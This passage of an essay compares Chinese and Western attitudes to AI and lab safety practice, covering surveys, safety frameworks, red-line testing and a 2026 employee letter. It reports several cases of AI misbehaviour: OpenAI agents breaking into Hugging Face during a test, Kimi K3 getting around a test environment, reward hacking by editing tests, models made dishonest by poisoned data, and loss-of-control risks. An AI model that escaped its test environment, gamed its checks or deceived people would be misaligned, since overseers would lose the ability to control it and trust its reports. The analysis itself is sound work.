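People who favour a cultural explanation often point to stories. Frankenstein's creature turns on his maker, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, the robots exterminate humanity. China has old stories about artificial beings too, but no equally famous one in which they take over. In the Daoist book *Liezi*, a craftsman shows a king a mechanical performer so lifelike that it winks at the royal concubines. The king is about to execute the craftsman, who takes the performer apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king ends up admiring the workmanship.

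The host of The Cognitive Revolution offered Brian Tse of Concordia AI a religious version of this argument, suggesting that the idea of a single, all-powerful AGI might echo the one God of Western religion and so appeal less in China. Tse replied that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

National history gives the cultural case more support. Chinese schoolchildren learn that foreign powers humiliated the Qing dynasty with better ships and guns, and that the country recovered by mastering modern technology. Someone taught this history may see fear of new technology as a step back towards weakness. The Industrial Party holds an extreme version of this view, but milder ones are common. When ByteDance released the video generator Seedance 2.0, Hollywood filmmakers and writers feared for their jobs. In China, a hashtag celebrating foreign praise for Seedance trended, and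 the director Jia Zhangke used the tool to make a short film. He wrote that cinema had always coexisted with new technology.

The evidence for a special respect for engineers is weaker. Edelman asked people whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. In China 87% trusted scientists and AI researchers, compared with 53% in the United States. But 87% of Chinese respondents also trusted "someone like me", and 83% trusted chief executives. If engineers had a special place in Chinese culture, respondents should at least have trusted them more than people like themselves.

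People in China also grow up with foreign stories about robots. Afra Wang, who grew up there, describes in *Mandate of AI* learning to think about robots from *Bicentennial Man*, a 1999 Hollywood film in which a gentle household robot gradually becomes human. A Chinese teenager of the same generation could just as easily have watched *The Terminator*.

### What the Party promotes and prevents

The state broadcaster's Spring Festival Gala, which hundreds of millions of people watch at Lunar New Year, has featured humanoid robots from the Hangzhou company Unitree performing kung fu, parkour and a nunchuck routine. Wang calls this kind of promotion "orchestrated optimism".

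State media also promote the optimism itself. In September 2026, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* reported that 69% of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. It suggested that the reasons could include everyday usefulness, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Readers learn that AI is useful and that most people in China already think so, which makes disagreeing a little more awkward.

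Criticism gets much less space. DT Next reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes after the crashes attracted wide attention online. State media compared worried taxi drivers to the Luddites. China also bans independent labour unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West, so Chinese illustrators who hate image generators can't set up a guild and call a strike.

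The Party has a strong interest in public optimism about AI because it claims credit for China's technological rise. If people came to see AI as a disaster, they might blame the government that had promoted it. Edelman asked people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI, but did not ask this in China, where it also left out its question about political leaning.

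Politics may also make people calmer about AI because they expect the government to protect them. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that people in China strongly believe the government will step in if anything goes seriously wrong, while people in the United States think large companies could escape weak supervision. Another Edelman survey found that 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% of Americans. A 22-year-old business student in Beijing told CNN that the government was fully capable of managing the risks. Kevin Xu heard something similar from researchers at the labs.

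### Getting richer, or getting left behind

Tse attributes the optimism to what people have lived through. His parents were born in Fujian province around the 1960s. In their lifetimes, he said, output per person has risen enormously, and extreme poverty has fallen from about 88% of the population in the early 1980s to almost nothing. Tse thinks people who saw this happen, or whose parents did, expect more from technology and good government.

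Qian points out that the same decades ruined many people. In the late 1990s the government let unprofitable state enterprises merge, restructure or collapse, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million workers in the state sector had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, a factory district of Shenyang in the north-east, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were unemployed. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in ten years.

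Qian argues that this taught people to see only one response to disruption as permissible, and that foreigners mistake that response for enthusiasm. If she is right, a Chinese respondent who praises AI may be as anxious as an American who condemns it. Shi Hongchao, a 51-year-old from Liaoning, the province around Shenyang, told CNN that everyone he knew said AI had entered every part of their lives. He would have been in his early twenties during the layoffs. He could have been expressing delight or resignation, and a survey would probably have recorded the same answer for both.

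### Testing the explanations

Taiwan and Hong Kong would offer the best test, because they share much of the mainland's culture but have had very different politics. The Ipsos, Edelman and Melbourne surveys include neither. Singapore is the closest substitute. About three-quarters of its citizens are ethnically Chinese, and its ruling party tightly controls the press but faces opponents in elections.

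Singaporeans are excited about AI too, and 81% trust their government to regulate it, the highest share of any country in Stanford HAI's comparison. But ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body, reports that 58% told Ipsos in both 2025 and 2026 that AI made them anxious. In China, fewer than half said in 2025 that they were nervous. People on the mainland may worry less than Singaporeans, or they may be more reluctant to tell a pollster.

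Indonesians are about as excited about AI as Chinese people are, which is a problem for any explanation that applies only to China. Malaysians and Thais are also among the world's most optimistic. Most Indonesians and Malaysians are Muslim, so belief in one all-powerful God can't be what makes people fear AI. These countries also have no Spring Festival Gala and aren't ruled by the Chinese Communist Party, so neither can explain their optimism.

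South Korea is some evidence that low public concern about AI doesn't require censorship. Only 16% of South Koreans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with half of Americans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). South Korea has a free press and powerful unions, and its people have little faith in their institutions. Edelman's (2026) average score for trust in business, government, media and non-profits is 46 in South Korea, 47 in the United States and 80 in China. Low concern doesn't necessarily mean enthusiasm, though, because Pew also let people say they were equally concerned and excited.

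South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia and China do share rapid growth within living memory. India has grown quickly too, and only 19% of Indians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI. But the share of Indians who say AI makes them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country Ipsos surveyed. So a growing economy doesn't guarantee that people will stay calm about AI.

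Survey results by age give the growth explanation some support. Edelman found that trust in AI was 59% among the young and 18% among the over-55s in Britain, and 40% and 23% in the United States. In China it was 88% and 86%. Something seems to offset the usual caution of older people there. They remember poverty, which people under 35 mostly don't, and having watched their lives improve could be part of the reason. But trust would also differ little by age if people in China habitually gave pollsters the approved answer.

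The strongest evidence against a cultural explanation is that Chinese trust in AI rose within a few years. Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* (2023) gives Edelman's figure of 72% of people in China trusting AI. The figure was 78% in November 2023 and 87% two years later, while the American figure stayed at around 30%. Ancient stories and memories of the Qing dynasty did not change in those years, but AI products improved, companies gave them away to win users, DeepSeek became famous abroad, and the government adopted AI Plus.

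General confidence in the future moved in the opposite direction. In Edelman's 2026 survey, the share of people in China who thought the next generation would be better off fell by 13 points, one of the two largest drops in 28 countries, according to ASIS International. If trust in AI came mainly from a belief that life keeps improving, that trust should have started to fall too.

Economic prospects are also a weak explanation for the difference among the young. In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei (2026) attributes the difference to the two groups' job prospects and economic outlook. But youth unemployment is high in China too, so many young Chinese people have good reason to be gloomy.

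Everyday use of AI probably matters more than any of these theories imply. A Morgan Stanley survey found that 80% of Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, compared with 54% of Americans. In the five countries Edelman surveyed, feeling well informed about AI was the strongest predictor of enthusiasm for it. People who like AI are also more likely to use it and read about it, so the surveys can't show which comes first. But useful help from a chatbot, with a tax form for example, is a better reason than anything in the *Liezi* to say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

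### Views that people hide

A list experiment measures opinions that people may not admit to. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I shop online every week", and says how many are true but not which ones. The other group does the same with those four statements and a sensitive one, such as "I think AI will do more harm than good". If the average answers are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has revealed their opinion on it.

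In 2024, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, with a colleague, published experiments of this kind on support for the Communist Party. Over 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly, but support was only 50–70% in the list experiments. List experiments have errors of their own, because people count carelessly when lists get longer. Even so, the gap is large enough to make the answers to any direct political question in China suspect.

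Nobody seems to have published a list experiment on Chinese attitudes to AI. If people hid their doubts about AI as often as they hid doubts about the Party, the 69% in the Melbourne survey would fall to between 29% and 49%. The American figure was 35%, so the difference between the countries could disappear. The correction is probably much smaller, since criticizing AI is far less dangerous than opposing the Party. A list experiment would not detect the influence of state television on people who sincerely believe what it has told them.

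Some of the difference may arise because Chinese respondents are more trusting in general, or more inclined to give a stranger a positive answer. China scores 33 points above America on average trust in institutions and 55 points above it on trust in AI. Subtracting the first gap from the second leaves about 22 points for AI itself, though this is a crude estimate.

### Worry among the optimists

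Chinese respondents also give pollsters some negative answers. In Edelman's survey, 39% thought business leaders were not being fully honest with employees about job cuts. Feng Ji, who founded one of the country's leading video-game developers, warned publicly that programs like Seedance would challenge intellectual property law. Anger among taxi drivers in Wuhan and the government's new guidelines on AI and jobs also suggest much more anxiety than the headline figures do.

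People can be optimistic about AI even if they believe it might kill everyone. Tse described a survey conducted after ChatGPT's release in which members of the Chinese public thought AGI could pose an existential risk but still wanted it developed, because they considered the risk largely controllable. In another survey, around 80% of Chinese students agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society. Tse cautioned that the samples were limited.

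Standard survey questions can't separate people who think AI will probably do good but could be catastrophic from people who see no danger. Suppose a student at Tsinghua thinks AI has a 95% chance of making the world much richer and a 5% chance of destroying it. She could truthfully tell Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. So could many effective altruists, even though they would spend their careers trying to reduce the 5% risk.

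Public optimism makes the labs' work easier. Chinese developers face few angry customers, no independent unions and no politicians campaigning against them. A graduate who joins Moonshot is unlikely to have to defend the choice to worried relatives. A founder who wanted to slow down would struggle to win support from people who mostly want better products.

These surveys are much weaker evidence about what researchers think, because none of them sampled lab staff. Even if the six developers employed 10,000 researchers between them, only about one in a hundred random samples of 1,000 Chinese adults would include one.

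Specialists may also see AI very differently from the public. In the United States, AI experts are much more optimistic than the public, which is worried about AI. Pew surveyed 1,013 of these experts in 2024, and 73% expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. Effective altruists and rationalists were a small minority of those experts.

China also has specialists who worry about AI. Dai Jiarun, an assistant professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, co-founded the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which is developing ways for outsiders to test advanced models. In the South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026), he told the reporter that a model's danger depended on what it could do, what it cost to run and what access people gave it. Someone who had sat in on meetings about AI standards told the same reporter that the meetings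 often turned into heated arguments.

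## What difference does the movement's absence make to lab safety practice?

Chinese labs could guard against catastrophe even if nobody there had heard of effective altruism. A lab can decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, test for them, employ people to work on safety, and tolerate staff who voice their fears in public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the labs with the closest ties to the movement, do all of this to some extent. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are useful comparisons because they are American companies that owe little to the movement's donors.

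### Promises and thresholds

Many Western developers publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. A developer might promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a virus until it has working safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023. METR, which grew out of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded, had helped develop the idea, so the practice came largely from people close to the movement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists outside oversight and regular revision among the frameworks' usual contents.

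At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Z.ai signed in Seoul and MiniMax joined later. According to AI Frontiers, companies around the world kept these promises unevenly, and by October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

xAI and Meta also signed, and both published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found Meta's relatively comprehensive, but thought that it set the trigger for action too high and left unclear who would decide. xAI's had numerical thresholds but covered few risks, and it didn't explain what the company would do if a model crossed one. So a lab can produce a framework without close ties to the movement, though perhaps not a very good one. Even xAI had some contact with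 the movement's ideas, since Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised the company.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that were drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance and closely follow the Seoul text. Brian Tse of Concordia AI sits on the alliance's safety committee, which may be one reason for the similarity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries on the need for safeguards. The companies renewed the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more about preventing severe risks, but DeepSeek did not take part.

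It is easier for a company to promise to manage risks than to list the conditions under which it would stop. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong post from around the same time, says that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy.

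The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published with Concordia in July 2025. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. In each area, a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks intolerable risk. Developers can release a model below both lines with routine monitoring. A model between them needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend work on it or keep it out of use.

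The two organisations used software from Britain's AI Security Institute to test Chinese and foreign models against these red lines, and found that none crossed them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted how similar the tests were to British and American ones. A later round of testing under the framework found that contaminating even 1–5% of the training data could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects.

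Concordia, which has ties to the movement, co-wrote the Chinese document most like a Western framework. The document doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, but Concordia's role is some evidence that the movement's presence makes a difference, even through one small group.

### Tests that outsiders can't see

Chinese companies rarely publish the results of safety tests on their own models, so it is hard to know how thorough the tests are. Citing one person familiar with the tests, Chow reports in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* that DeepSeek has tested internally for severe risks. According to the LessWrong post, DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model. These reports could both be accurate, since DeepSeek could have tested the model without telling anyone. However, outsiders can't distinguish a careful private test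 from no test, and DeepSeek can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Z.ai has been more open. The Future of Life Institute credited both Z.ai and xAI with disclosing more about how they assess risks than they had in the previous edition of its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers still thought that companies in general tested for too few dangers and that the companies' outside evaluators were far from independent.

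The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a large government think tank, also tests Chinese models. *ChinAI #351* gives its July 2025 results for 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai: one was rated a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 the academy added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark.

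The academy and Ant Group also checked DeepSeek's R1 model. They found that 6% of its reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, involved sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. A tester at METR would more likely have read the same reasoning for signs that the model was planning to deceive someone.

Concordia runs the broadest independent comparison of AI model risks in China. Its monitoring platform began with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia puts every company's models through the same tests, which avoids one weakness of self-assessment, that each company chooses its own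 tests.

In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after the launch of a second version of the platform, *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

A model's risk can rise even as its safeguards improve. Suppose an index multiplies a model's hacking ability by the share of dangerous requests it agrees to help with. An old model with an ability of 20 that helps with half of them scores 10. Its successor helps with only a quarter, but its ability has quadrupled to 80, so its score doubles to 20. A new version of a testing platform can also include harder tests, so some of the severalfold rise may come from the change in method.

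The lack of progress on loss of control matters more for judging the movement. If the movement's influence had produced much better protection against the danger its members fear most, Concordia should have found progress at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. A general trend across 15 developers could hide progress at those two companies, but it suggests that the whole industry has a problem.

### Safety work that also helps the product

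Western labs have senior staff responsible for the risk that models will have the wrong goals. Google has a vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and Meta has a director of alignment and risk. In 2026, the visitors to Chinese labs found that safety researchers there focus mainly on content, compliance and misuse.

Despite its name, ByteDance's new AI data and safety department doesn't look much like an alignment team. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (August 2026) says it ranks alongside Seed, the company's research arm. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team, and most of its known work is finding, cleaning and generating training data. Good data can make a model safer. In October, Concordia's newsletter reported on a new safety department at ByteDance,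 which may be the same one.

DeepSeek has worked on "reward hacking", which Western safety researchers also study. It happens when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. Concordia's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for preventing this in October 2026. A DeepSeek paper that Liang Wenfeng co-wrote calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Liang had apparently told his investors nothing about danger in May, but the paper doesn't show that he has begun to fear extinction, because DeepSeek would want to fix reward hacking anyway, as customers won't pay for an agent that cheats.

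Moonshot changed more visibly. In the spring, its technicians told visitors that safety research was overrated. In August, news broke that its Kimi K3 model had got around a British test environment, and Concordia reported that by the end of October the company was curbing the model family's use for cyberattacks. Moonshot had a practical reason to do this, since Forbes had reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents, including Kimi and DeepSeek models and an older version of Claude, to attack as many as 100 organisations. Such limits work better on Moonshot's own servers than on downloaded copies.

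Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019, when Tse was advising OpenAI. A staged release gives a developer time to see how a few people use or misuse a model before everyone gets it. That time is especially useful to a company that publishes its model's weights, because it can't recall them once they are public.

Within a few months, and without any known help from the movement, all three companies adopted precautions similar to those of their Western rivals. Each precaution also protects customers, the company's reputation or its standing with regulators. A company gains much less from promising to stop developing a profitable model if it crosses a red line, and the Chinese labs differ most from Anthropic on this kind of promise.

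### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

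Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms. They included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Ben Mann, the Anthropic co-founder who had called himself an effective altruist in 2019. Some signatories had doubts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

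In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the employees' letter the most important open letter in years. He noted that it did not spell out the full existential threat, so people could sign without agreeing on how bad things could get.

Most of the signatories were probably not effective altruists. Fewer than 45 people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had signed up for the San Francisco conference in February, and about 25 times as many signed the letter. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed even though Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly against such ideas on the same day. By 2026, people in Western labs could express this worry without belonging to the movement, although the movement had done a lot to make it respectable.

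None of the letter's prominent signatories works at a Chinese lab. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, Thinking Machines and Anthropic among their employers, and no Chinese company. A few less prominent employees of Chinese labs could still have signed. But the letter was a poor test of Chinese opinion, because an engineer at DeepSeek would have been petitioning the US government, which restricts her company's supply of chips. A comment published with the letter called an American-backed effort vital to "the liberties of the free world", which would probably have made signing harder.

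Zhao and another signatory, Meta vice-president Dawn Song, both earned their first degrees at Tsinghua. Two people are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that a Chinese education doesn't stop researchers from speaking up once they work somewhere that allows it.

Chinese readers heard about the letter by the next morning, when Yicai published a short, neutral report. A longer article on Huxiu, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) ("More than 1,100 OpenAI and Anthropic employees call for AI brakes"), explained that the letter, unlike the pause letter of 2023, came from inside the leading labs. It also reported that some academics and people in the industry suspected that leaders who had fallen behind wanted to change the rules through regulation.

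The reaction to Amodei's own call for pacing in September was much harsher. *China Daily* compared his proposed coordination with OpenAI and Musk's company to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (reported in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). Experts quoted in Qi's (2026) *Global Times* article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

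NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reported a more specific objection to the idea from an engineer who had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His objection was about who would control AI, and he could hold it while believing that the danger was real. In December, Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that Chinese AI experts wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation.

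### Other reasons for the gap

A shortage of chips can explain why a Chinese lab does less alignment research, but not why it hasn't published a safety framework, which a few people can write without many chips. xAI has one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. None of the three has strong ties to the movement. The institute isn't a neutral judge of the labs, because Jaan Tallinn co-founded it and its index rewards the kind of disclosure that the movement has long encouraged.

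Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suspects that Chinese models aren't advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American developers. He said Chinese companies might have to speed up before they could feel those risks too. Moonshot's change of attitude fits this explanation well, because it came as the company's models approached the frontier and began to misbehave in the same ways. But a company can plan for such risks before its models reach the frontier. Cohere, a Canadian developer well behind the leaders, has published a safety policy.

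A Chinese lab that has satisfied the regulator gains little by also explaining itself to the public. According to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Beijing relies on legal duties for developers, national standards, security assessments and outside testing, and hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside companies, which Anthropic advocates. American developers wrote their first safety frameworks when almost no law required them to, so the movement's ideas had much more room to shape the result. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a framework, so some of the practice no longer depends on anyone's convictions. The LessWrong post argues that Beijing already has the tools to impose the same duty.

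Competition leaves little time for testing in either country, but Chinese developers may have even less. They released 16 models in one month of 2026. If a company had held a model back for three weeks of extra testing, its rivals would have released about ten in the meantime.

These pressures could explain much of the difference without any influence from the movement. They explain less well why xAI and Meta wrote down thresholds and Z.ai didn't, since all three had promised to and all face commercial pressure. Western labs hire from the same pool of people, face questions from the same journalists and read one another's frameworks. Once Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs, a rival without one looked careless. Having none would have done Z.ai much less harm in Beijing.

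### Would Chinese labs be better off with it?

Some critics think China has been lucky to escape the movement. Its donors and thinkers feared a race to build AGI, but they funded OpenAI and started Anthropic, which now lead that race. In this view, talk of an all-powerful technology also attracted ambitious people who wanted to build it first. Open Philanthropy's $30 million bought a seat on OpenAI's board, but the company kept building more powerful models.

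The movement's influence has not reliably restrained the labs it reached. OpenAI had a safety framework, dangerous-capability tests and a large safety staff, but its agents broke into Hugging Face during one of those tests. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gradually abandoned their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

The critics' other charge is that the movement fed hostility to China. If superintelligence decides who controls the future, it matters greatly which country builds it first. Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. In February 2026 his company, Anthropic, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Such disputes make it easier for Beijing to dismiss Anthropic's safety proposals. Chatham House's *Is AI really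 getting out of control?* (2026) urges readers to take the company's warning seriously, but not to let it be used as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry.

The movement's defenders can reply that the race had other causes, since OpenAI existed before Open Philanthropy's grant and Google could pay for large models itself. Much of the talk of a race with China also came from businessmen with a commercial interest in it. Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, supplied data to AI developers. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The movement's funders also supported some of the organisations that brought Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on red lines.

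This reply is only partly convincing, because Anthropic would have been much harder to start without Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, and it probably did make the race faster. But if the movement's money did harm, that is not an argument against testing whether a model can help make a virus. Shanghai AI Laboratory used British testing software without adopting Amodei's views on export controls, and Moonshot or DeepSeek could do the same.

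Chinese labs' different safety practices have also been useful to Western companies. According to NDTV's *Explained*, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because the more tightly restricted American models were less helpful. The investigators needed a model that would examine malicious code without refusing. An attacker would want the same kind of model, and Z.ai cannot tell whether an investigator or an attacker has downloaded its weights.
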